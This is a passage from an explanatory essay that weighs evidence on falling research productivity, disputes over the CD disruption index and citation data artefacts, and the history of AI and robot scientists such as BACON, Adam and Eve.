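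Bloom and colleagues anticipated this, which is one reason their study covers the whole economy as well as single products. The figures for the economy include the benefits of any new technology, and they also show a decline. Other economists worried about the opposite error. In their models, a growing economy has more and more products, so the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each product stays the same. Research productivity could then be constant for every product but appear to fall in the national figures. The studies of chips and crops avoid this error because they follow research on one product at a time.

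Together, the two kinds of evidence make it unlikely, but not impossible, that research productivity has stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues admit that the search for entirely new products could be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers had gone into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely because they know of no reason why the number of people searching for new products would stay fixed as the population grows.

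The national figures depend on total factor productivity, which Guzey and Rischel think nobody should use to measure innovation. Their objection has some merit, because total factor productivity is what remains of economic growth after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, so it reflects much besides technology. Clancy notes that Dietrich Vollrath, another economist, attributes part of its slowdown in the United States since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often. Neither change has much to do with science. The measure of effort is also imperfect, because it includes spending on books, music and films and leaves out research in other countries.

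But errors of this kind would have to be enormous to reverse the result. Of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, a factor of 23 comes from the rise in effort and less than a factor of 2 from slower growth. For research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would have had to become 23 times faster, so an economy that started at 1.5% a year would now be growing by about 35%. No plausible correction to the statistics would reveal growth that fast. Still, the benchmark is demanding, since a country with perfectly steady growth fails it whenever the number of researchers rises.

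### Patents as a measure of ideas

All the evidence so far measures ideas by their effects, such as yields and sales. These can stagnate even if researchers have plenty of ideas, because someone still has to turn the ideas into products and persuade people to use them. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separately whether research still leads to ideas, as measured by patents, and whether those ideas still lead to growth.

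One study linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which include the many small and private companies missing from stock market data. Research spending roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded companies alone, the ratio fell, which may help explain why earlier studies found a decline.

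More patents could mean more trivial patents, so Fort and colleagues also looked at quality. They counted how often other firms cited the patents, and how many patents were "breakthroughs", whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures were higher per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, though breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom, then dropped sharply before starting to recover.

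They also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 4.6%. Doubling the spending still yields less than twice the patents, but returns improved over the four decades. In one test, however, the average number of patents per firm declined over time after they allowed for research spending. Only one of their 17 other tests, which used different measures of patents and research, showed a similar decline.

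Patents also remained valuable to the firms that held them. In the first five years of the data, a firm whose collection of patents grew 10 percentage points faster increased its sales per worker about 1.2 points faster. In the last five years, the figure was 3.7 points. This doesn't prove that patents caused the growth, since a thriving firm may patent more, but it gives no sign that patents have become worthless. Fort and colleagues found that the growth remaining after they allowed for patents declined after the early 1990s. They suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

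Patents are not obviously better than crop yields as a measure of how many ideas researchers have. They are closer to ideas, since each describes a particular invention, but firms keep some inventions secret, and patents differ greatly in value. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting harder to find. The kinds of firm that patent have also changed. Manufacturers held 73% of breakthrough patents in the 1970s but only 12% in the 2010s, when firms in software, telecommunications and data processing were the leading source. If a software patent takes less research than an engine patent, patents per dollar could rise without researchers becoming any more inventive.

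Patents are an especially poor measure of the science that interests King. Nobody can patent a law of nature, so neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's theory of relativity would appear in the data.

The two studies also contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues count patents while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. For example, an industry might start with 1,000 patents and 100 researchers who produce 100 new patents a year, and later have 4,000 patents and 200 researchers who produce 300 a year. Yearly patents per researcher have risen from 1 to 1.5. But the total number of patents now grows by 7.5% a year instead of 10%, with twice as many researchers, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by more than half. Fort and colleagues similarly write that more research predicts more patents but need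 not make the number of patents grow faster.

The patent data also cover a period in which US research productivity changed relatively little. Bloom and colleagues calculate that it fell 41-fold across the economy between the 1930s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold after the 1980s. A patent record that starts in 1977 therefore cannot explain most of the national decline. It challenges the results for individual firms more strongly, because those start in 1980.

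### Markets and institutions

If researchers have as many ideas as before, something else must be holding back growth. Karthik Tadepalli argued in the magazine Asterisk in 2025 that markets are the constraint. His example is a laboratory that keeps developing better seeds, which farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of the seeds or think them too risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity, even though the scientists had done their job.

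Tadepalli's main evidence is that the most productive firms no longer gain market share as they once did. An economy's productivity depends on each firm's productivity and market share. Decker and colleagues found that the average American firm's productivity had kept growing at its old rate, but less productive firms had gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates concluded that the economy had become less dynamic mainly because lagging firms had stopped catching up with the leaders. Tadepalli admits that nobody knows why. He suggests that dominant firms may be shutting out rivals, that regulation may deter new firms, or that investors may have become worse at identifying firms that will succeed.

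He relied on the April 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper when he reported that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The results in the 2026 version are less dramatic, with the boom and drop described above. His claim that inventors are as productive as ever depends partly on the threefold figure, but his argument about markets does not.

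The market explanation, though, works better for the sales of firms, and for the slowdown in American growth since the early 2000s, than for the long rise in the effort behind each technical improvement. Bloom and colleagues measured Moore's law by the number of transistors on a chip, which does not depend on how many chips a company sells. Their measure may still overstate how much harder progress on chips has become. Clancy reports that Kressel, a contributor to the same OECD volume, agrees that fitting in more transistors has become harder, but points out that chip researchers also work on other goals, such as energy efficiency. Some of their effort therefore went into progress that Bloom and colleagues did not count.

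How much additional researchers, human or machine, could achieve depends on the cause of the decline. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation where one of Fort's co-authors works, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a huge supply of AI researchers is what the economy needs. If the obstacle is in markets, extra researchers would help less.

The way research is organised may also be at fault. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be doing more "defensive" research, to protect their position instead of improving their products. Ekerdt and Wu attribute part of the decline to changes in who becomes a researcher. Clancy lists other possible causes, including private companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce, and pressure on scientists to write papers that others will cite. In these cases, it would be fairer to say,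 as King does, that humans are getting worse at science. But research productivity would fall in the same way if the simpler explanation were true and the remaining problems were harder, so the growth figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Falling productivity and total progress

Progress can continue at the same rate while research productivity falls, as long as research effort rises enough to make up for it. Chips kept improving by about 35% a year while research productivity fell 18-fold, because companies put 18 times as much research effort into them. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at a constant rate.

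A large fall in research productivity can even be a sign of enthusiasm for a field. Productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though each improvement in chips made the next only slightly harder (b is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy). Because better chips were useful to almost every industry, companies kept expanding their research and used up the easier improvements sooner. Research productivity alone would therefore make chips look like a failure, when they are one of the most successful technologies of the past fifty years.

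But the effort has to keep growing. In the general equation, growth can stay constant only if

growth of A = growth of S ÷ b

US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s. With b at 3.4, that is enough to sustain total factor productivity growth of about 1.3% a year. If effort grew by only 2% a year, the sustainable rate would drop to about 0.6%. If effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

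Spending a fixed share of national income on research would not be enough to prevent such a slowdown. Scientists' wages rise along with income per person, so the number of effective researchers that a fixed share can pay for grows only as fast as the workforce. A country can delay the slowdown by spending a larger share of its income on research, but that share can't rise forever. Once it stops rising, steady growth in this model requires a growing supply of researchers.

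## Are papers and patents breaking less new ground?

Figures for spending and growth cannot show whether researchers are overturning old ideas or adding to them. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) instead used citations, the references that papers and patents make to earlier work, and concluded that both papers and patents had become far less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. In 2023 *Nature* published a version of the study covering 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and more than 300 media outlets reported it. In August 2026 the journal published a critique that attributed most of the decline to missing data, along with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk defending their result.

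### How the index works

The study uses the CD index, which Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. The letters stand for "consolidating" and "disruptive". If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite the discovery without citing the work it built on. If it strengthens the earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count only works published in the five years after the paper. The score ranges from −1 (every work counted cites both the paper and at least one of its references) to 1 (every work counted cites the paper but none of its references).

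Suppose 6 later works cite only the paper, 4 cite the paper and its references, and 10 cite only the references. The score is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10) = 0.1, so the paper is slightly disruptive.

If the database has lost the paper's reference list, the 4 works that cited both are counted as citing only the paper, and the 10 works that cited only the references drop out of the sum. The score becomes (10 − 0) / 10 = 1, the highest possible. Any paper without recorded references, however ordinary, gets this score if at least one later work cites it, and no score if none does.

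### The reported decline

Park and colleagues illustrated the index with two papers that led to Nobel Prizes. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced rival models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix, scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which built on established theorems to develop a method for calculating electronic structure, scores −0.22.

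The average score fell in every field. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls in the 2021 version of the study.

| Type of work | Field | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, from 1945 | Social sciences | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, from 1945 | Physical sciences | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, from 1980 | Computers and communications | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
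| Patents, from 1980 | Drugs and medical | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Percentages make the change look more final than it is. A fall of 100% in physics and chemistry means that the average score reached 0, which is the middle of the scale. A field averages 0 when its disruptive and consolidating papers balance out, so physicists and chemists had not necessarily stopped breaking new ground.

Park and colleagues found the same trend among papers in leading journals and among Nobel-winning discoveries, so they doubted that an increase in poor papers was the cause. They also looked for signs of a decline in the wording of titles. Verbs such as "produce", "form" and "make" were common in the earliest decade of their data, but by the last decade "improve", "enhance" and "use" had largely replaced them. They took all this to reflect a real change in how people do science, and attributed it partly to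 researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work.

They found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant, but their share fell because the total number of publications grew enormously. A steady number does not support Simonton's claim that genius is extinct. The finding fits King's claim about the average scientist better. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was remarkably stable throughout the twentieth century, so a smaller share of disruptive papers also means fewer of them per author, provided that the scores are right.

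### Missing references

Vincent Holst, a doctoral student at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and his co-authors argued that the scores are wrong in a preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024). They traced the problem to a bug in the plotting software that Park and colleagues had used. The software left the highest values out of two charts without warning, so readers could not see that 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents had a score of exactly 1, although the averages still included them.

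Most of these works seem to have a perfect score of 1 because they have no recorded references. Holst and colleagues could not obtain that information for the papers in Web of Science, the commercial database used in the original study, so they examined SciSciNet, a free alternative. There, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. For patents, the figure was 78%. They then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents.

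Gaps in the records can create a false trend because they became rarer as databases improved. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the true average is 0.02 in every year, and that 30% of the papers from 1945 lack a reference list but only 2% of those from 2010 do. Papers without a list score 1, so the measured average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31 for 1945 and 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.04 for 2010. The measured average falls by almost 90% even though the true average is unchanged.

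When Holst and colleagues removed the works with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. This correction is crude because it also discards any paper that made its predecessors obsolete. But they got a similar result in SciSciNet by removing only the works without recorded references.

Holst and colleagues also explained why Park and colleagues had missed the problem despite their safeguards. The original statistical model adjusted for the number of references in each paper, but it treated their effect as gradual, when in fact the score jumps to 1 if a paper has none. When Holst and colleagues added a separate term for works with no references, the share of the variation in papers' scores that the model explained rose from 15% to 95%.

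Another safeguard was to shuffle the citations at random while keeping the number each paper made and received. A paper with no recorded references still has none after the shuffle, so it keeps its perfect score. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell in the shuffled data almost exactly as it did in the real data, even though random citations can't reflect any change in how scientists think.

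### The reply

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a preprint of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) ran the critics' improved model on their own original data. The score still fell, by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They pointed out that the critics' table also contained statistically significant declines, which Holst and colleagues had not discussed.

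Park and colleagues argued that a fall of 0.082 is large by comparing it with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). A fall of that size would take a paper from the 93rd percentile to the middle of the ranking. When they left out every paper without references in SciSciNet, as the critics recommended, average disruptiveness dropped by about 16 percentile points. Measured the same way, the growth of research teams over the period amounted to 28 points, and the shift towards citing older papers to 13.

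Park and colleagues also attacked the critics' data. In SciSciNet, 23.1% of works have a score of 1, compared with 4.3% in Web of Science. One reason is that the critics kept items that one wouldn't expect to have references. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, and the sample includes editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books. The 100 hand-checked papers also came from SciSciNet. Park and colleagues found 48 of them in Web of Science, where 45 had proper reference lists. Their study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was not a research article.

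Park and colleagues also object in principle to discarding everything without references, because this would remove some of the clearest breakthroughs in the data. Several founding patents of biotechnology, including one on monoclonal antibodies, cite no earlier patents because there was little to cite.

### What the two sides still dispute

"Most of the decline disappears" and "the decline survives" can both be true. The original averages for papers fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The remaining fall of 0.082 is about a quarter of the first and a sixth of the second. The comparison is rough, since the model also allows for other changes in citation habits, but even on the authors' own figures most of the headline decline is gone. The rest is easily distinguished from zero, but almost any difference would be in a sample of more than 20 million papers.

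It is harder to judge whether the remainder matters. The comparison with Nobel Prizes also shows that the index barely separates Nobel-winning work from ordinary work on its two-point scale. Scores are so close together that a tiny change moves a paper past nearly half of the others.

Park and colleagues' defence of Web of Science also has a gap. They showed that it often has references that SciSciNet lacks, but this does not establish that its 972,161 scores of 1 are real. Papers with that score make up 4.3% of the database and add 0.043 to its average, while Park and colleagues put the average paper's score at 0.040. If both figures cover the same papers, the rest average slightly less than zero. Opening a random sample of the Web of Science papers that scored 1 would be a more direct test than anything either side has reported from SciSciNet.

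The two groups also disagree about the shuffled citations. Park and colleagues say that shuffling largely preserves R, the number of works that cite only a paper's references, so the real and shuffled averages were bound to move together. When they left R out of the index, the real scores declined and the shuffled ones stayed flat. But they also explain that without R, shuffled scores are always close to 1, because a random work hardly ever cites both a paper and one of its references. The shuffled scores would therefore have stayed flat whatever had happened to science, so they are a weak baseline.

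*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted their critique. The critique's title had become milder, and now says that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. The correction removes a reason to believe that science is becoming less groundbreaking, but Holst's university, VUB, quoted his supervising co-author Vincent Ginis as saying that it does not show that science is becoming more so.

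The argument continued after publication. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Holst says his team reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis, and that Funk says they did it improperly. Outsiders can't easily check, because the database's owner does not let researchers share the data. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) took no side and blamed the closed data for much of the confusion. They noted that the Trump administration had cited the 2023 study in a policy paper on restructuring American research funding. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was still unresolved, though he saw signs of a possible compromise.

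### Patents before 1976

The patent evidence has another flaw, which is easier to settle. The database Park and colleagues used begins in 1976, so they ignored references to older patents. An inventor in 1980 mostly cited patents from before 1976, while an inventor in 2005 rarely did. The earliest patents in the study therefore lost most of their references, which made them look disruptive.

*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2026), an updated version of a 2024 study, gives an example of citations missing from the original data. A patent issued in 1980 cites 13 earlier patents, all from between 1958 and 1974, but the data include none of these citations. For a patent issued in 2003, the data include all 11.

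Macher and colleagues restored the missing references and recalculated the averages. The score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the score for 2010 stayed at 0.05. The decline shrank from 0.34 to 0.04, so the cut-off explains 88% of the original figure. They tested this explanation by pretending that the records began in 1986 or 1996. Each time, a steep "decline" appeared just after the false starting date.

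Park and colleagues measure the drop from 0.09 to 0.05 relative to its starting value, which makes it a fall of more than two fifths. Macher and colleagues compare it with the full range of the index, from −1 to 1, which makes it a fall of only 2%. Their comparison is more sensible because 0 has no special status on this scale.

Their correction also casts doubt on the fall of 0.155 that Park and colleagues report for patents under the critics' model. That model adjusts for patents with no recorded references, but not for patents missing only some of them. Suppose the patent in the example with 6, 4 and 10 citing works is missing half its references, and that 2 of the 4 and 5 of the 10 had cited only the missing ones. The score becomes (8 − 2) / (8 + 2 + 5) = 0.4, four times the true value.

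Macher and colleagues also counted citations to patent applications. Under a 1999 law, the US patent office publishes applications 18 months after inventors file them, and later inventors often cite the application instead of the granted patent. With these citations included and the data extended to 2016, the number of highly disruptive patents had grown since 1980, especially after 2008, whereas Park and colleagues had found it stable. More breakthroughs in total do not necessarily mean more per patent or per inventor, because the number of patents has also grown.

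### More papers, more citations

Even perfect records would leave some doubt. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) argues that the index falls systematically as people publish more. In the first example, if the field grew and the number of later works citing only the paper's references rose from 10 to 90, the score would fall from 0.1 to (6 − 4) / 100 = 0.02, even though citations of the paper itself had not changed. Longer reference lists can also lower the score, because an author who cites 60 works is more likely than one who cites 15 to include both a paper and something it was based on. According to The Economist, Petersen's team reanalysed the data and suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

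Park and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They tried several versions of the index that adjust for growing reference lists, and every version declined. They also complain, fairly, that the period Petersen's team studied, 1995 to 2015, begins after the steepest part of the reported fall.

*Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023) raises a separate problem, which is that the yearly average gives every paper the same weight. A paper with a score of −1 and two citations cancels out a paper with a score of 1 and a thousand citations. As the number of little-read papers grows, the average increasingly reflects them rather than the work that scientists use.

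### An inventory of 105 studies

Defenders of the finding reply that it no longer depends on one study. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend and reports that the large majority found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the five people who compiled the list. The compilers started with 1,587 works that cite at least one of four well-known articles on the index, added others by hand, and kept those with original evidence about change over time.

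Their involvement does not make the list wrong, but it matters how many of the studies are independent of one another. INSEAD describes them all as independent, yet the list includes Park and colleagues' own reply to Holst. Many of the others apply the same family of indices to the same few databases. At least 20 studies on the list use Microsoft Academic Graph. At least 8 use SciSciNet, which was built from Microsoft Academic Graph and which Park and colleagues consider too unreliable for the critics to use. If missing references distort one such study, they may distort the others in the same direction.

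Studies that don't use citations, such as those that analyse patent text or measure how often new firms displace old ones, are more valuable because gaps in reference lists cannot affect them. Wu and colleagues cite Bowen and others, who analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. But Fort and colleagues, who also compared the wording of patents, found more breakthroughs per research dollar at the end of the period they studied than at the beginning.

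Some of the remaining studies have little to do with science. They cover 4,114 car models, 12,554 mobile products, Japanese woodblock prints and a style of Brazilian dance music, and all found declines. The car study begins in 2014 and found that earlier models were more likely to be disruptive. But the first models in any collection have no predecessors in it to resemble, so they may look original for the same reason that patents from 1980 did.

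The inventory also lists exceptions, with disruptiveness rising in fetal surgery, in AI research after 2014 and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error would not produce increases mostly in young or fast-changing fields. This is a reasonable point in favour of the index, although young fields also have fewer earlier papers to cite.

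### Does the index measure innovation?

Other critics think better data would not help. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argued in June, in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, that the index describes citation habits, and that nobody has shown that those habits reveal which ideas replaced which. They were responding to a *Science* paper that used a version of the index to argue that older scientists do less disruptive work. In that version, three later works are enough for a paper to count as disruptive. If two cite the paper but not its references, and one cites both, the score is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

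They then ranked countries using the data from the *Science* paper. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its articles counting as disruptive, and Nigeria second, with 56%. India was 26th and China 66th. Few people would take this as a ranking of which countries produce the most groundbreaking science. The ten highest-ranked countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, against 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently, perhaps replacing well-known international papers with local ones.

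The ranking is strong evidence against comparing scores between groups that cite differently. Scientists in 1945 and 2010 also cited differently, so the same doubt applies to the long decline. But Larrègue and Gingras go too far if they mean that the scores contain no information. The index seems to reflect disruption weakly, along with many other things. Nobel-winning papers score higher on average, and Park and colleagues say earlier research found that the scores correlate with experts' judgements.

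Even a perfect measure of disruption would not measure progress. In 2026 Newig, Rose and colleagues argued in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that science advances mostly by accumulation. They cite an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, most of them honoured by the Nobel or similar prizes, in which virtually all had built on earlier knowledge instead of making it obsolete. Even relativity kept Newton's mechanics as a special case. They add that high scores can come from "pseudo-novelty", when authors present an old idea as new and ignore the people who had it before. If scores fell because this happened less often, the fall would be an improvement.

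Funk accepts much of this. He told Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023) that some extremely important discoveries are not disruptive, and that if he had his way, he "wouldn't call it disruption". People probably think science is failing as much because of that word as because of the data.

### Turnover and titles

Two other measures of new ground don't use the CD index. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans looked at which papers in a field attract the most citations and how quickly newer papers replace them. Clancy reports that they found slower turnover among these papers as fields grew larger, and took this as a sign that the canon was becoming more rigid. Holst's objection is much weaker here, because a paper without a recorded reference list doesn't automatically score highly on this measure. But turnover may be slow because newer papers can't get noticed, or because the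 most-cited papers describe methods that everyone still needs.

Staša Milojević instead counted distinct phrases in paper titles, as a rough guide to how many concepts researchers are working on. Park and colleagues had also studied titles, and found that the number of different words divided by the total number of words fell by 76.5% to 88%, depending on the field. That ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows, since a second million titles will mostly repeat words from the first million. Milojević avoided the problem by drawing the same number of phrases from each field every year.

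Her count, which runs from 1900 to 2020, rose at varying speeds for most of that time but has fallen since about 2005. Clancy describes this as apparently the longest such decline on record. The timing is hard to reconcile with the CD index, which dropped most steeply in the decades after 1945, when the range of concepts in Milojević's samples was still expanding. Her figures suggest that any narrowing of science is recent and began around the time the measured decline in patents was levelling off.

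## How do robot scientists work, and what have they found?

King's forecast depends on machines that already do some science, whether or not human research has declined. His robots are the longest-running evidence that such machines exist. The programs that preceded them could reason about data but could not collect it.

### Programs without laboratories

DENDRAL, the Stanford program, interpreted the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and weighs them. The same atoms can fit together in many ways, so DENDRAL used rules of thumb from chemistry to search for structures that could explain the fragments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls DENDRAL the world's first expert system, meaning a program that does specialist work by applying a large body of explicit knowledge.

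The group then wrote Meta-DENDRAL, a variant that took chemical structures and their spectra as input and proposed rules connecting the two. DENDRAL could use these rules in its own searches, as Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010).

BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed, looked for equations in tables of numbers. When two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. When one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. It stopped when the result stayed constant. The table shows these rules applied to the planets' distance from the Sun (D, in multiples of the Earth's distance) and the time they take to go round it (P, in years).

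| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the first step is to divide D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply D/P by D, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply these two terms. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

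King and Zenil note that the claim to have rediscovered Kepler's laws was controversial because BACON worked on effectively clean data. Kepler himself had to work out the distances from the planets' positions in the sky, and to suspect that distance and time were connected at all. BACON therefore automated only the last step of Kepler's discovery, which was probably not the hardest. Later programs needed less help. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2009 search that recovered conservation laws from motion-capture recordings of moving objects.

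All these programs still depended on people to make the measurements. King credits Jan Żytkow, another of BACON's developers, and his colleagues with being the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

### The first robot scientist

King's team wanted a machine that could choose its own experiments as well as run them. They picked baker's yeast because biologists can obtain strains that each lack one of its roughly 6,000 genes. A strain missing a gene may be unable to make a substance it needs to grow. If adding a chemical to its food lets it grow again, the missing gene probably controls a step that comes before that chemical.

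In *The Robot Scientist Project*, King, Young and colleagues (2005) describe how their first system reasoned about such experiments. They wrote a logical model of how yeast makes three amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each reaction in the model turns some chemicals into others and needs an enzyme, a protein that a gene codes for. The model predicts that a strain will grow if and only if an unbroken path of reactions leads from its food to all three amino acids.

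The system formed hypotheses by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. A cell that grows must be able to make tryptophan, one of the three amino acids. If a cell does not grow, perhaps it cannot make tryptophan. This does not follow logically, since the cell could be missing something else, but it suggests that the deleted gene codes for an enzyme in the pathway that makes tryptophan. The system generated rival hypotheses of this kind and then looked for experiments that could distinguish between them.

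Finding the cheapest possible series of experiments takes too much computing, so the system estimated the total cost of starting with each available test:

expected cost = C + p × c × J(positive) + (1 − p) × c × J(negative)

C is the price of the test, p is the probability of a positive result, and c is the average price of the other tests. J measures the uncertainty that would remain after each result and is roughly the number of further tests needed.

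Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and each further test costs £20 on average. A £10 test that can confirm or rule out only one hypothesis has a one-in-four chance of finding the answer. Otherwise it leaves three hypotheses, which take about two more tests, so its expected total cost is 10 + 0.75 × 20 × 2 = £40. A £14 test that splits the hypotheses into two pairs always leaves one more test to do, so its expected total cost is 14 + 20 = £34, and the system would choose it even though the test itself is more expensive.

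The team tested this on genes whose functions were already known. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the system had eight yeast strains and nine chemicals, the most expensive of which cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Testing each strain with one or two of the chemicals gave 360 possible experiments, which would have taken more than 180 days to run. The team allowed the system five rounds, or ten days.

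*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The strategy also performed about as well as people. Scientific American reported that the robot had matched graduate students and spent less money.

The 2004 result was a rediscovery, and a person still had to move the trays of yeast in and out of the incubators. For five of the eight genes, the available chemicals could only narrow the answer to a group of two to four enzymes. But people supplied no ideas while the experiments were running. The system designed each experiment and interpreted the results.

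### How Adam worked

Adam, which the team installed at the end of 2005, had a freezer, incubators and robot arms, so it could run the whole cycle. It first repeated the 2004 task and did slightly better. The team then set it to look for something new, the genes that encode "locally orphan" enzymes. These are enzymes that yeast is known to have but whose genes nobody has identified.

The new model covered more than 1,000 reactions instead of about ten. Purely logical abduction was too slow at that scale, so Adam also compared genes across species. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 results describes the cycle in detail for one case, an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine.

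1. Adam searched its model for reactions without a known gene, and kept those whose loss should affect growth.
2. It looked for genes that code for the same enzyme in other species. For the lysine enzyme, its database contained only one, from the rat.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar genes and found three. Each became a hypothesis that this gene codes for the enzyme.
4. It deduced from the model that deleting the right gene should change how yeast responds to chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme. Three such chemicals were in stock.
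5. It grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, both with and without each chemical, and measured how cloudy the liquid became as the cells multiplied. A plate of 96 wells held 24 repeats of each of the four combinations.
6. Statistical software checked whether the chemical had affected the two strains differently. It had for all three genes, so the results supported all three hypotheses. Adam could then use such findings to update its model and begin again.

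In this search Adam chose its tests by the simple rule in step 4, not by weighing prices as the 2004 system had.

Adam needed many repeats because the effects were small. Most deletions with obvious effects had already been discovered. Of the 20 genes Adam investigated, 14 had a relative elsewhere in the yeast genome, left by an ancient duplication. If one copy can partly replace the other, a strain that lacks one still grows almost normally.

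Each hypothesis stated a fact about one gene rather than a general law. King and colleagues argued in 2018 that most hypotheses in modern biology are of this kind. If they are right, Adam's way of forming hypotheses is close to common practice in the field, though very different from Newton's.

### What Adam found

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. Its experiments confirmed 12 that had no previous evidence. Six others already had good evidence in the scientific literature, but this was missing from Adam's database. These six served as an accidental check on the method, since Adam had picked the right genes without that evidence. The experiment for one hypothesis was inconclusive, and one conclusion was probably wrong.

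The probable error concerned the gene BCY1. Adam predicted that the gene coded for a particular enzyme, and that 11 chemicals would therefore affect yeast lacking the gene differently from normal yeast. All 11 did. But biologists already knew that BCY1 helps to regulate other enzymes, which could explain the same results. Adam's model did not include regulation, so Adam could not generate this explanation. The gene may do both jobs, but the growth tests could not show whether it does.

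Adam's evidence was indirect because Adam had measured growth, not the enzymes themselves, so the team tested the three lysine hypotheses by hand. They purified the proteins that the three genes code for, put each in a test tube with the ingredients for the reaction, and found that all three catalysed it. They also made strains that lacked two of the genes, and the results agreed with Adam's conclusions.

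One of those three genes was already in a database as coding for the enzyme, so the laboratory checks directly confirmed only two of the 12 new findings. All 12 count as "confirmed" because Adam's own experiments supported them, but ten of them rest on growth tests of the kind that probably misled Adam about BCY1. Those ten may still be right, since the six matches with the literature suggest that the method usually works.

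Adam's two discoveries were modest, but they made it a landmark. Biochemists had studied the lysine enzyme since the 1950s, partly because a drug that blocked it might kill fungi without harming people. Adam is no longer in use, and King told Discover that he planned to donate it to a museum.

### Eve and the search for drugs

The team installed Eve, the second robot scientist, in early 2009 to look for drugs. Drug companies usually start by screening, or testing every compound in a large collection to see which ones affect a chosen target, such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. Standard screening doesn't use early results to choose later tests.

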